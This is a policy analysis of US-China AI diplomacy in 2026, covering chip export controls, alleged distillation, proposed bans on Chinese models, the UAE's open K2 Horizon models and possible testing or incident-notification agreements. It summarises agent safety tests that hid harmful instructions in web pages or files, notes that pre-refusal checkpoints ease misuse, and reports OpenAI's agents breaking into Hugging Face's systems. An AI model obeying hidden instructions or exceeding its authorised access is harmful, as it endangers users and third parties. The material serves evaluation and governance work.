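The United States says the November rule only stops companies from evading existing controls. China's Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that the United States had "repeatedly overstretched the concept of national security" and gone against the two sides' consensus, and he promised "necessary measures". The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) describes a tacit bargain in which Washington held off on new technology restrictions while China supplied critical minerals. American officials had already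 complained that shipments of rare earth magnets were too small and too slow. Whether China has retaliated against the rule is unconfirmed.

The American officials who discussed AI cooperation with China had just asked for tighter chip controls, which was awkward. Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer, who led the American side in September's AI talks, both favoured stronger controls while the Commerce Department resisted them, according to Indian Defense News' *US Tightens AI Chip Export Curbs Ahead of Trump's China Visit* (2026). The department said the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

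### Leverage or provocation?

Supporters of chip controls can argue that the controls give Washington something to trade for an agreement on testing. Dexter Roberts of the Atlantic Council told The Business Times that export controls upset Beijing "practically more than anything else right now other than maybe Taiwan". If he is right, China would value relief from them highly, and Washington would have less to offer if it eased them before reaching an agreement. Controls may also slow the arrival of the strongest Chinese open-weight models, which would leave more time to assess dangers that first appear in closed models.

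Critics can also cite Roberts's remark. If Beijing sees the controls as an attempt to hold China down, it may see a safety agreement as the next step. The leverage from the controls may also be temporary. Z.AI's shares fell 6.8% the day after the announcement, while those of the Chinese chipmaker SMIC rose by as much as 9% because investors expected more demand for domestic chips. If Chinese companies learn to do without Nvidia, Washington will lose its bargaining power, and Beijing will probably still resent the controls.

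The leverage argument is sound in principle, but it depends on someone offering to trade chips for safety measures. The bargain described above exchanged restraint on technology for minerals, and no public American offer has linked chips to joint tests or limits on releases. Such an offer would also be difficult to design, because any chips China received for testing its models could help it train more dangerous ones.

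Chip controls don't remove China's own reasons to want safer releases, because a Chinese bank is about as exposed to a good hacking model as an American one, whatever chips China can buy. The controls do more to make China doubt that Washington wants an agreement for the same reasons.

### The accusation of copying

Distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, is a standard technique. The dispute is about Chinese companies that allegedly distilled closed American models in breach of the terms of use.

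In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens through millions of requests since at least late 2024, "likely" with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies say the companies pooled premium subscriptions and used resellers known as "transfer stations" to hide where their requests came from.

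The advisory lists the American models that the agencies say each company used, and often the purpose, such as improving software engineering. For example, it alleges that Moonshot took significant amounts of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Outsiders can't check these claims without the companies' account records, and some entries are odd. The agencies say DeepSeek did its copying for R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away. These entries don't refute the main accusation, but they give Chinese officials an easy way to dismiss the document.

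In October, Anthropic added its own allegations, saying that large volumes of requests were extracting Claude's reasoning. It also stopped users from editing earlier parts of a conversation (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). Anthropic gains commercially if customers distrust Chinese competitors, though it can also see activity on its own accounts better than anyone else can.

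China's Commerce Ministry called the American allegations groundless. A spokesperson described distillation as a neutral method that developers everywhere use, and threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). In July the ministry had also said that some American companies distilled Chinese models (Curierul Național, *China respinge posibilele sancțiuni americane împotriva companiilor de IA*).

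The ministry is right that distillation is common, but this doesn't answer the accusation about disguised accounts and resellers. Distillation is also different from building on published weights, which developers release partly so that others will build on them. Anysphere, the American company behind the Cursor coding tool, built its flagship model on one from Moonshot in this way.

### Why copying makes tests harder to share

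Fear of distillation would give a laboratory good reason to be careful about joint tests, though no official has publicly said that it prevents them. If American testers gave a Chinese institute the full records of a closed model solving 200 hacking problems, the institute could use them to check the score, but a developer could also use them as worked solutions for training. Even the problems alone would be useful for training if they came with an automatic grader, because a model could practise on them until it passed.

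Defences against copying could also distort Chinese institutes' tests of American models. The agencies advise American companies to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation. Companies can also send suspected copiers to a weaker model without telling them, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). The warning signs include use with no idle periods and new accounts that quickly reach their limits. An institute in Beijing that put thousands of test questions to Claude through an ordinary account would probably look much like a copier.

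It might then measure the wrong model without knowing it. If a closed model solves 60% of a set of tasks, and the company secretly sends 30% of the requests to a model that solves only 20%, the institute will measure

0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20% = 48%.

If the agreed threshold were 50%, the closed model would seem to fall below it. The institute could avoid this by asking the American company for approved access, but the company would then have to trust the institute with the kind of output it is trying to protect.

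Open-weight models largely avoid both difficulties, because testers run them on their own computers. Establishing a model's marginal risk would still be harder, since that also involves closed models.

### Curbs on Chinese models

American officials have discussed restricting Chinese open-weight models since at least the summer of 2025, when the Commerce Department reportedly drafted rules that other advisers blocked. The release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 revived the idea. The options included sanctions, security warnings, and an executive order making American companies liable if they hosted Chinese models, according to The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*, which relays an Axios report.

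Companies that use the models quickly objected. On 22 July the start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 founders and companies wrote that losing access would raise their costs while foreign competitors kept theirs. Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* raises a practical objection by asking how a ban would treat a Chinese model that an American start-up had improved, or a derivative hosted in Europe.

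By September Congress was advancing a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). In November the Treasury and the White House science office were discussing requiring companies to disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use, though it was unclear whether the idea was gaining support, according to a Reuters report in Hindustan Times, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. China's embassy replied that politicising technology would "only stifle global AI advances".

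The most detailed proposals came on 20 November from Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of two House committees. They want to ban Chinese models from federal systems and contract work and remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, as Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports.

Very little of this is in force. A Department of Homeland Security order excludes DeepSeek's technology from federal civilian agencies. Z.AI is on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist, but as of October the US government had not added any Chinese developer to the list over distillation. Private companies can still use Chinese open-weight models in their products.

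### Can a finding be trusted if it may justify a ban?

An assessment of a model can become part of a case for trade restrictions, as it did in the chairmen's report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The report cites a NIST finding that Z.AI's newest model had the strongest cyber skills of any open-weight model released to date. It also cites an American developer's report that the model could build complete attacks about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

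Z.AI could not easily call this slander, because its own ExploitBench score for GLM-5.3 came close to the one CAISI had reported for Mythos Preview. Both countries could accept that GLM-5.3 is good at hacking, but a ban on it in American government offices would not follow from that finding. The report describes break-ins at South Korean banks in which the attacker reportedly used a DeepSeek model, and no restriction on American users would have prevented them.

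A restriction on users makes more sense if the model is unreliable or hides a backdoor. The committees make that argument, but they say that Chinese models' behaviour and security can differ in ways "ordinary evaluations may not detect". This may be true, since testers can miss a well-hidden backdoor, but it also means that no ordinary test could clear a Chinese model. A developer in Beijing would then have no commercial reason to give American testers early access, because a bad result could hurt its sales and a good one would not lift a restriction based on nationality.

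Official warnings can also frighten customers away. Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, predicted that Washington would create just "enough regulatory risk that every regulated enterprise backs off", without a formal ban. If he is right, a Chinese reader cannot easily tell a warning about danger from an attempt to protect American companies' sales.

A hypothetical example shows how much harm this suspicion can do. Suppose 20 of 100 models are dangerous, and two institutes each correctly flag 18 of them. One institute is neutral and also flags 8 of the 80 harmless models by mistake. The other, whose government wants grounds for a ban, flags 32 of the harmless models.

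| | Models flagged | Actually dangerous | Chance that a flagged model is dangerous |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral institute | 26 | 18 | 69% |
| Institute with a motive | 50 | 18 | 36% |

The second institute is just as good at finding dangerous models, but its warnings are about half as reliable. Its clean results remain useful, because only 2 of the 50 models it clears are dangerous. Outsiders who suspect such a motive will discount even an honest institute's warnings in the same way.

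Open weights partly remedy this because a Chinese or neutral institute can repeat the test. CAISI could also run the same tests on American open-weight models and publish both sets of results before anyone proposes a restriction. But better testing would do little to persuade Beijing if high scores led to bans only for Chinese models.

### Open models as foreign policy

Both governments also want other countries to use their companies' models. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, a speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, Xi (2026) said countries should "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". He promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminar programmes over five years. Reuters' *Xi pitches China as leader of a new global artificial intelligence order* described the speech as a challenge to Pax Silica, an American-led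 initiative on supply chains for AI and critical minerals.

Xi later proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of large emerging economies at its summit in New Delhi. He also suggested a shared cloud platform, according to The Daily Jagran (2026). The aim was to offer an alternative to expensive or proprietary Western systems. It is unconfirmed whether the other members have accepted either proposal, or whether the community would test the models it shares.

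The American effort is less settled. The House committees call for an "American Alternative" and cooperation with allies, and the bill in Congress would promote the use of American open models. It is unconfirmed whether Washington's programme for exporting American AI supports any open-weight model abroad. For now Chinese developers have the advantage even in America. The Business Times reported that by July Chinese models' share of usage by American companies on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, was nearing a record 60%.

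Washington has also given foreign customers a reason to want weights they can keep. The newspaper reported in July that the government had pressed American laboratories such as Anthropic to curtail foreign access to advanced models. No first-hand or major news source has confirmed 张颖's account that export controls briefly took Fable 5 offline in June, nor has any confirmed a suspension aimed only at foreign nationals. But even the reported pressure shows the risk of depending on a closed foreign service. A hospital in Brazil that runs a downloaded model can keep using it if Washington restricts access, although it may not get the next version.

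China can't guarantee foreign access to the next version either. In July Chinese officials discussed security risks with Alibaba and other developers, and one option was to restrict foreign access to the best models. The talks were at an early stage and officials planned no enforcement, according to people familiar with the matter. Such a restriction would conflict with Xi's message about openness, but it might help an agreement, because Beijing would be accepting that some models should not be free for everyone to download, which American critics of Chinese releases also believe. Much would depend on the reason, since withholding a model because it could help attackers would fit a shared safety rule, but withholding it to keep an economic advantage would not.

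Negotiators could also use other parts of Xi's speech. He asked for early warning and emergency response systems and said that AI must always remain under human control. He also opposed "overstretching the national security concept", the phrase his Foreign Ministry used against the chip rule four months later. A proposal for joint tests would probably be easier for Chinese officials to defend at home if it were open to developing countries and separate from export controls.

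Competition for foreign users could create demand for independent assessments, because a government choosing between Kimi and an American model would want an evaluation that neither developer paid for. But the American and Chinese governments would be embarrassed if a model they had promoted failed, so they have some reason to prefer vague tests.

### Are calls for a slowdown aimed at China?

In September Amodei called on developers to "pace the frontier", with support from Sam Altman and Elon Musk. China Daily, a state-run newspaper, described this as a coordinated response to Chinese competition, intended partly "to blunt China's AI advance". It compared the proposed cooperation to a club that had drafted its rules before announcing the guest list, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*.

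The best answer is that the compulsory tests Amodei wants would bind American companies too. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he adds automated AI research to the dangers the tests would cover, and would let the government block a model that presented unacceptable risks. If only American companies had to obey such a law, it would help their Chinese rivals. For example, if the Americans were six months ahead and the law halved their speed while Chinese developers continued as before, the Chinese would catch up in a year.

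Chinese institutions also describe many of the same dangers. China Daily wrote that the two countries should cooperate "where neither can manage the consequences alone", and it called the planned AI dialogue an opportunity.

However, this doesn't fully answer the charge. If both countries slowed down equally, the Americans would keep their lead, and Amodei also supports chip controls that could widen it. China would have to accept second place for as long as the slowdown lasted, so officials in Beijing would have good reason to refuse, even if they thought Amodei sincere. China would give up much less under a rule that applied only to models with a particular dangerous ability, because its developers could still try to overtake the Americans in everything else.

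### Which disputes would block an agreement?

The events of 2026 suggest that chip controls and accusations of copying need not stop all cooperation. China rejected the distillation advisory on 9 September, but the two sides discussed AI on 20 September and announced their dialogue and incident channel within the following week. The chip rule did not prevent Trump and Xi from meeting three days after its release. These steps required little of either government, however, because neither had to rely on the other's tests or restrain its own companies.

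Joint tests of open-weight models could probably continue despite the disputes over chips and copying, since each institute can run the models on hardware it already has and neither needs the other's closed models. Competition to supply the developing world need not stop the tests either, and customers there may help by asking for the results. This would change if China demanded chips as a condition for talks or suspended the dialogue in retaliation for the next export rule.

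The dispute over market bans is much harder to set aside. If Washington uses safety findings to exclude models because they are Chinese, Beijing will have a strong reason to reject those findings, even if they are accurate. A general slowdown under the present chip controls would also be hard to agree on, because China would have to accept the American lead. Distrust over copying would mainly block agreements that require sharing closed models' outputs, including any that judge an open release by comparing it with the best closed model.

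## What can the UAE and other smaller AI powers contribute?

The United Arab Emirates can offer other governments large models whose training data and code anyone can inspect, which makes them unusually well suited to joint tests. It also does business with both the United States and China. But it depends on American chips, and none of its developers is known to have published a test of how much a model could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer network.

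### Who makes the models and who controls them

The Institute of Foundation Models (IFM) makes the K2 models. It is part of MBZUAI, the state-backed AI university in Abu Dhabi, and has worked from Abu Dhabi, Silicon Valley and Paris since May 2025, according to the state news agency WAM (2026). IFM's founder, Eric Xing, is also the university's president.

TII, the government research centre, makes the Falcon models, and the non-profit Falcon Foundation helps companies adapt them. In Computer Weekly's *Falcon and beyond*, TII's chief executive, Ray O Johnson, describes Abu Dhabi's AI research as "safe, transparent and sovereign by design", but the article contains no test results.

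G42 is a technology company that builds data centres and sells computing power, partly through its cloud division, Core42. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE president's brother and national security adviser, controls G42, according to Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*. Its investors include Microsoft and the American firm Silver Lake, according to EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026). Because so few people are in charge, the UAE could probably decide quickly to hold back a dangerous model, but anyone in the country who examined G42's work would have little independence from Sheikh Tahnoon.

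Emirati funds invest in both the United States and China. MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund, has backed OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. G42 has divested from Huawei, but the Emirati funds ADIA and Mubadala still invest in China, according to June Park, a political economist quoted in EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026). The UAE also belongs to BRICS, the group to which Xi has proposed an open-source AI community.

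### K2 Horizon

On 3 September 2026 IFM released K2 Horizon, a family of six fully open models. MBZUAI (2026) called it the largest fully open release in history. The models' Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use, change and sell them. The technical report, *K2-Horizon* (2026), lists 380 checkpoints (copies of the models saved during training), 21.6 terabytes of training data, the logs of 58 training runs and 17 collections of code.

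The computation estimates in the table cover pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, and use six operations per active parameter per token. The last column assumes 750 Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of peak speed, the example used earlier for the American chip rule.

| Model (billions of parameters) | Intended use | Tokens (trillions) | Operations | Time on 750 chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
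| 0.9 | Watches and glasses | 5 | 2.7 × 10^22 | 1 day |
| 3.7 | Phones | 22 | 5.0 × 10^23 | 19 days |
| 7 | Phones | 22 | 9.2 × 10^23 | 35 days |
| 32 | Laptops and private servers | 22 | 4.3 × 10^24 | 164 days |
| 36 (about 4.7 active) | Private servers | 22 | 6.2 × 10^23 | 24 days |
| 375 (about 24 active) | Large companies | 15 | 2.1 × 10^24 | 82 days |

All six are well below the 10^25 operations at which the EU presumes systemic risk, although the estimates leave out later training and the compute used to generate about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text. Since the licence is free, the EU probably requires little more from IFM than a copyright policy and a data summary.

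Yet the flagship is a strong model. In IFM's own tests, it ranked first or second on most coding and agent benchmarks against four other open-weight models, including GLM-5.2. But IFM's headline comparison leaves out Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, which were stronger Chinese models.

### What an outside assessor can check

An assessor who has only a model's weights can measure what the model does but has to guess why. Assessors of K2 Horizon can also search its pre-training data for laboratory procedures, attack code or questions from a supposedly unseen test.

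Outsiders could run the same test on successive K2 checkpoints to find the stage of training at which a skill appeared. When GLM-5.3 became much better at building attacks, by contrast, they had to take Z.AI's word that fine-tuning was the cause.

An assessor could also test how well filtering out dangerous material works by retraining a small model with some of the data removed. A laboratory with 750 chips could train two versions of the 3.7-billion-parameter model in about six weeks and compare them, though a model that small may learn too little biology for the comparison to be conclusive.

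Openness also makes it easier to catch exaggeration. In its launch statement, MBZUAI claimed that a new technique makes the models roughly three times as fast, but the technical report gives a gain of up to 2.2 times.

However, the published datasets cover only pre-training. For the later stages, which shape a model's refusals and its skill as an agent, IFM provides code to regenerate the data, but the regenerated text would probably differ from the original. Publishing a dataset also does not prove that the developer used nothing else. An assessor could partly check this by training from one checkpoint on the published data and seeing whether the result roughly matches the next checkpoint, which would take much less compute than repeating the whole run.

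The same material helps attackers. Some checkpoints date from before the models learned to refuse requests, so an attacker who started from one would have no refusals to remove. This adds only a little risk, because removing refusals takes little effort anyway, and it saves honest testers the same work. *Jais 3* (2026) describes a family of Arabic models that starts from the finished K2 Horizon models and reuses some of their training data, with gains of 9 to 35 points in Arabic. Someone could use much the same method to add hacking skills.

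### What the published tests measure

IFM's safety evaluation is long and unusually frank, but it mainly measures whether the models refuse harmful requests, not how much harm they could do. The K2 team excluded weapons of mass destruction, deception and persuasion from its scope.

In the chat tests, the flagship scored 0.976 out of 1 for refusing openly harmful requests but only 0.760 on requests for help with cyberattacks. The team then tested it and three Chinese open-weight models as agents on the same 254 malicious tasks and 57 harmless ones. Some of the malicious tasks hid the harmful instruction in a web page or file that the agent had to read.

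| Share of tasks | K2 Horizon | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious tasks in which the agent gave no usable help | 58.3% | 71.6% | 65.4% | 58.7% |
| The same, with hidden instructions | 37.5% | 55.0% | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| Harmless tasks completed | 86.0% | 77.2% | 89.5% | 86.0% |

K2 Horizon did worst on the malicious tasks, though the gap between it and DeepSeek's model is far too small to matter. The team concluded that none of the six models should work unattended with broad powers.

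These results are useful to a company that plans to run the model as released, but much less useful for predicting what the model would do for an attacker who first removes the refusals. A model can also look safe because it is incompetent. The smallest K2 model gave no usable help in 90% of the malicious web tasks, and the team suspects this was partly because it could not operate the websites.

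In January 2026 IFM published K2 Think V2, an earlier reasoning model with 70 billion parameters. MBZUAI's *K2 Think V2* (2026) reports that the model refused 89.5% of requests to write attack code. It scored 83% in a category covering privacy and physical safety, and MBZUAI labelled the risk level "Critical" but released the model. That may have been reasonable, since the category does not concern weapons, but MBZUAI did not name any result that would have stopped the release.

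It is unconfirmed whether TII has tested a Falcon model for dangerous abilities.

### The partnership with the United States

Trump and the Emirati president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, unveiled the plan for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi in May 2025. G42 is to build it and run it with American companies. The UAE promised strict measures to prevent technology from being diverted, and the two governments agreed to tighten checks on customers' identities. The computing power is for large American cloud companies and other approved providers, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025).

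Much of the campus has not been built. The first 200 megawatts are nearly finished, according to El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial*. Iran, at war with the United States and the UAE, named the site as a target. Planners are now dividing the project into smaller, fortified sites, according to anonymous sources who spoke to Reuters (Stan, 2026, *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*).

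*Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), a rule issued in July, now lets Emirati government agencies, G42, Core42 and eight American companies receive the most advanced chips without a licence. For G42 and Core42, this permission ends on 6 April 2027 unless the US government acts. If they have not become "U.S. companies" by then, a term the rule does not define, they must apply to keep it. Government agencies have no such deadline, but their permission does not cover state-owned corporations or the agencies' grantees. The rule names neither MBZUAI nor TII, so unless they count as government agencies, they probably have to apply for approval themselves or rent chips from an approved company.

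Both texts set conditions on hardware, but neither forbids Emirati researchers from working with Chinese scientists, and the K2 team had no evident difficulty testing Chinese models. Everyone who uses chips under the July rule must have approval, so a Chinese institute could not set up its own machines in Abu Dhabi under that rule. It might rent a small amount of computing power without reaching the limit in November's American rule, but a cloud company on the campus would still have to verify its identity.

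The informal pressure may be stronger. One explanation experts gave EnterpriseAM for the April deadline is that it leaves Washington a way out if AI technology reaches China. Until G42's permission is secure, its managers have good reason to avoid even a lawful project with a Chinese institute if it might annoy American officials.

### A host for talks or tests

The UAE would be more useful as a host for AI testing than for talks between the United States and China. The two governments can already talk without an Emirati host, but neither wants to give the other its secret test questions.

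Such a laboratory would need very little of the planned campus. K2 Horizon's flagship is 758 gigabytes, so ten chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each could hold it. Larger models and repeated attempts would need more, but still a tiny fraction of a gigawatt. A government agency would also be a safer host than G42, because the agency's chip permission has no expiry date.

"Digital embassies", an idea already under discussion in the Gulf, could help protect the test questions. Estonia, for example, keeps copies of government databases in a data centre in Luxembourg that local officials cannot enter without Estonian approval. Emirati officials have been prominent in the discussions, according to Jesse Marks, a consultant quoted by EnterpriseAM, though no Gulf state has a digital embassy yet. An American and a Chinese institute could each keep its questions on servers it controls in the same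 building and test the same model. Marks warns that whoever controls a data centre can in theory see what runs inside it, so both institutes would have to inspect the building.

The case against the UAE as host is mostly political. The UAE carried out dozens of airstrikes against Iran alongside the United States, and the July rule cites its help in the war. Chinese officials could reasonably regard the UAE as an American ally. If G42 became an American company, investigators with an American warrant could demand its data wherever it was stored, including any records a Chinese institute kept on its servers.

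Data centers in the UAE also face physical danger. Iranian strikes in March damaged two Amazon sites there, and in September Amazon said it could not restore data kept in only one of its zones in the country.

### A publisher of test methods

IFM has already done part of this work. In its agent tests, every model gets the same tools, permissions and tasks. It also published results in which its own model did badly, which is a good sign in an evaluator. The six models can help researchers develop tests too, because they include small and large models trained in a similar way that can be compared. The K2 team found that models of every size were weak at refusing harmful actions, such as running malicious code.

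Its methods would be hard to accept as neutral, partly because closed OpenAI models graded the answers. A laboratory without access to those models could not repeat the grading, and OpenAI could withdraw them. An open-weight grader would solve this if someone checked its grades against human ones.

One safety test counts refusals of hostile requests about Emirati institutions, but its score combines requests about members of the royal family with requests about critical infrastructure. Publishing political and security results separately would fix this, as it would for CAISI's reports on Chinese models.

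The UAE's investments could also make its safety tests look biased. If an Emirati institute found a dangerous flaw in a model from OpenAI or Anthropic, the finding could lower the value of MGX's stake in that company. A bad finding about Kimi or GLM would help IFM's own models compete. The UAE could reduce suspicion of bias by joining the network of testing institutes and letting other members repeat its tests.

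### A developer that tests before release

This role suits IFM best. As far as outsiders can tell, it doesn't depend on sales of a hosted service, so a delay of a few weeks should harm it less than it harms Moonshot or Z.AI. Xing told Reuters that he wanted K2 Horizon to be "a reference point for what a truly open model release can look like", CNA reported. IFM could make its next flagship model a better reference point by fine-tuning it for misuse as a test and publishing the results before the weights.

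The first such test would probably be reassuring, because stronger Chinese models are already available and K2 would add little to the danger. IFM could therefore set the precedent at little risk. Starting would be much harder once an Emirati model led the field and a bad result meant withholding it.

The UAE's record so far is poor. G42 and TII promised in Seoul to hold back dangerous models, but MBZUAI did not sign. WAM's *Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence launches second edition* (2026) reports that G42 helped launch K2 Think V2, but it is unconfirmed whether G42 applied its own safety framework to that model. The K2 Horizon report is dated November, two months after the weights came out, and it is unconfirmed whether the team finished its safety tests before release.

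National prestige is another reason to publish. MBZUAI said that the release "cements the UAE's leadership", and G42 sells "sovereign AI", meaning computing power that foreign governments can use under their own control. An Emirati model that failed a public test would damage the UAE's reputation in AI, but a ministry choosing a system might well prefer a supplier that had once withheld a model.

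### Singapore, France and India

Of the smaller AI powers, Singapore has contributed the most to testing. Besides giving its name to the Singapore Consensus, it led part of the institutes' third joint test despite having no leading model of its own.

Mistral Large, from the French developer Mistral, gave several institutes a common model to test in 2025. Mistral has also signed the European Code of Practice, so a regulator can ask how it decides on a release. No comparable Emirati rule is yet known that would let a regulator ask the same of IFM.

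India's contribution was diplomatic. The declaration from its February 2026 summit was general, but it showed that a country aligned with neither the United States nor China can still get both governments to endorse the same document.

These contributions would be more useful together. Singapore's institute could lead a test of K2 Horizon with American and Chinese teams. Each team could use its own hardware, and nobody would need the UAE's campus or the developer's permission. If the teams' scores differed, they could check both the training data and their own methods for the reason.

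## Which forms of agreement could work?

Current proposals range from a shared vocabulary to a worldwide limit on AI training. The more demanding ones would do more to keep a dangerous open-weight model off the internet, but they require the United States and China to open laboratories or data centres to each other, which neither has offered to do.

| Form of agreement | Who must join | What they disclose | How others check | What a bad result triggers |
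| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common terms and response levels | The two governments | Their definitions | By comparing official texts | Nothing automatic |
| Incident notification | The two governments, with reporting rules at home | Basic facts about serious incidents | Poorly, unless a victim speaks up | A message, then reassurance or help |
| Parallel tests of published models | One testing institute on each side | Methods, settings and scores | Anyone can repeat the test | Warnings to defenders |
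| Agreed tests before release | Governments that can bind their developers | Unreleased weights, in confidence | A second institute tests the same file | The developer withholds the weights |
| Limits on development | Nearly every country with many AI chips | Where the chips are and what they do | Inspections, chip monitoring, intelligence | Sanctions, then other forms of disruption |

### Common terms and response levels

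Liu Chong heads a technology and strategy centre at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank with ties to China's Ministry of State Security. In September 2026 he proposed that the two countries agree on a common language for AI risk before trying to agree on rules, according to Newspim's *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국*, a Korean report relaying the South China Morning Post. They would define how independently an AI system must act before it counts as dangerous, which behaviour counts as a security incident, and when growing risk should make a developer slow or stop training. Neither country would have to share its technology or model weights.

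Liu thinks the technology changes too fast for fixed red lines, so he prefers responses that become stricter as the risk grows. This suits closed models, whose developers can tighten controls at any time. An open-weight developer can take intermediate steps only before publication, when it can still delay release or show the model to selected partners. The parties would therefore need to agree on a level of risk above which nobody publishes weights, which would itself be a red line.

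Shared definitions could easily have no effect. Chinese sources define "loss of control" in many ways, as the researcher Zilan Qian has noted, and either government could dispute a definition indefinitely. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, acknowledges this difficulty and recommends starting with a narrow definition that can be expanded. It builds on a call by the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV for both countries to separate a "genuine security threat" from mere competition in technology. A definition that covered breaking into a power grid but left out market share and general intelligence would make that distinction.

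The more demanding agreements also depend on such definitions. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" after the Shenzhen meeting, but that China's short record of the meeting adds little detail. Nobody can check whether a guardrail exists until the two governments define the term. MacCarthy and Schonander had argued in May that the first official talks should aim for a common understanding and leave specific outcomes for later.

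Liu and the Center for American Progress also agree on the more practical step of sharing safety work. Liu wants mature safety techniques to become a public good, and the American think tank wants both countries to publish their research on keeping models under control. It argues that the United States might benefit from publishing even if China did not publish its own research, because Chinese developers could build the American results into models that people everywhere download. This is a good argument for publishing research on topics such as safeguards that survive fine-tuning. It is weaker for detailed studies of how safeguards fail, which also help people who want to break them.

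### Incident notification

The US-China incident channel has no published rule for when to use it, and three American experts suggested different ones to VOA. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent accessing websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She said an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

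The July attack on Hugging Face would meet Triolo's trigger, because OpenAI's agents broke into an American company's systems. It would probably not meet Chan's, because nobody was hurt and the damage was small. Yet another government would want to hear about a near miss like this before a more capable group of agents did the same thing. The break-in at an Australian government portal would not meet even Triolo's trigger, read literally, because the target was in neither country.

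If the threshold is low, officials will receive a notice about every minor intrusion and stop reading the notices carefully. The parties could use Triolo's trigger for agents that a developer runs itself, because one report about such an agent may reveal a fault in a whole training programme. They could use Chan's trigger for agents that anyone else runs.

Triolo also said that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. These would work for OpenAI's own agents but would help much less if someone rented servers in Brazil, ran a downloaded Chinese model and broke into an American hospital. The Chinese government might never hear of the attack. The hospital would know about the break-in but perhaps not that an AI had carried it out. The cloud company could identify the account but would not normally know what software its customer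 was running.

In this case Washington would probably have to contact Beijing, even though the model was Chinese. Chinese officials could then say the attack was not theirs, ask the developer whether the model had a known flaw, and warn their own hospitals. An agreement should therefore require the government that learns of the incident, usually the victim's, to notify the developer's government, which would have to reply. Cloud companies would also have to preserve their records.

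A channel between two countries does not help a third country. For example, the South Korean banks whose attacker reportedly used a DeepSeek model had no claim on the United States or China under the September texts.

Governments may also be reluctant to admit a weakness to a rival. Triolo thought the channel's durability would depend on how it protected sensitive information. This objection applies mostly to the technical details, which can wait, since a first notice needs little more than the time, the target and a statement that the government did not order the attack. But outsiders could rarely prove that a government had kept quiet about an incident, so this form of agreement relies heavily on each side wanting the other to be well informed.

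Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, doubted that the relationship could support much more than the limited results of September's summit. If he is right, notification may be the most that is practical for now.

### Testing models that are already public

In their June article in The Wire China, Loke and Casper call the governance of open-weight models "unusually promising" for cooperation between the two countries, partly because institutes can test published weights without anyone's permission. They also think the governments share an interest in preventing a disaster, because one serious incident could turn the public in both countries against open models.

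Cooperation could begin with a technical working group, advised by developers, that meets regularly to compare concerns and good practice. If that went well, the group could write shared standards for high-risk open-weight models and later propose red lines for closed models too. None of this requires a treaty. Each institute would announce its method, test the same model file and publish its scores, which any competent laboratory could check.

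Loke and Casper are right about access, but they underrate how one-sided the programme might look to Beijing. Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, while the strongest American models are closed, so a programme limited to published weights would test China's best models but only America's second best. CCTV, quoted by the Center for American Progress, also made it a condition for talks that Washington first prove that any rules are "equally effective against its own companies", and it named Anthropic. The institutes could partly answer this by testing equal numbers of models from each country, beginning with gpt-oss and Nvidia's Nemotron on the American side, but this would still leave out the closed models that worry Chinese officials most.

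The timing is a more basic problem, since the weights are already public when the tests begin. But developers replace their models every few months, and they can use findings about one release to decide what to test in the next. Parallel tests would also show the institutes how much their methods differ while little depends on the results. Discovering this during a dispute over whether a Chinese company may publish its new flagship model would be much worse.

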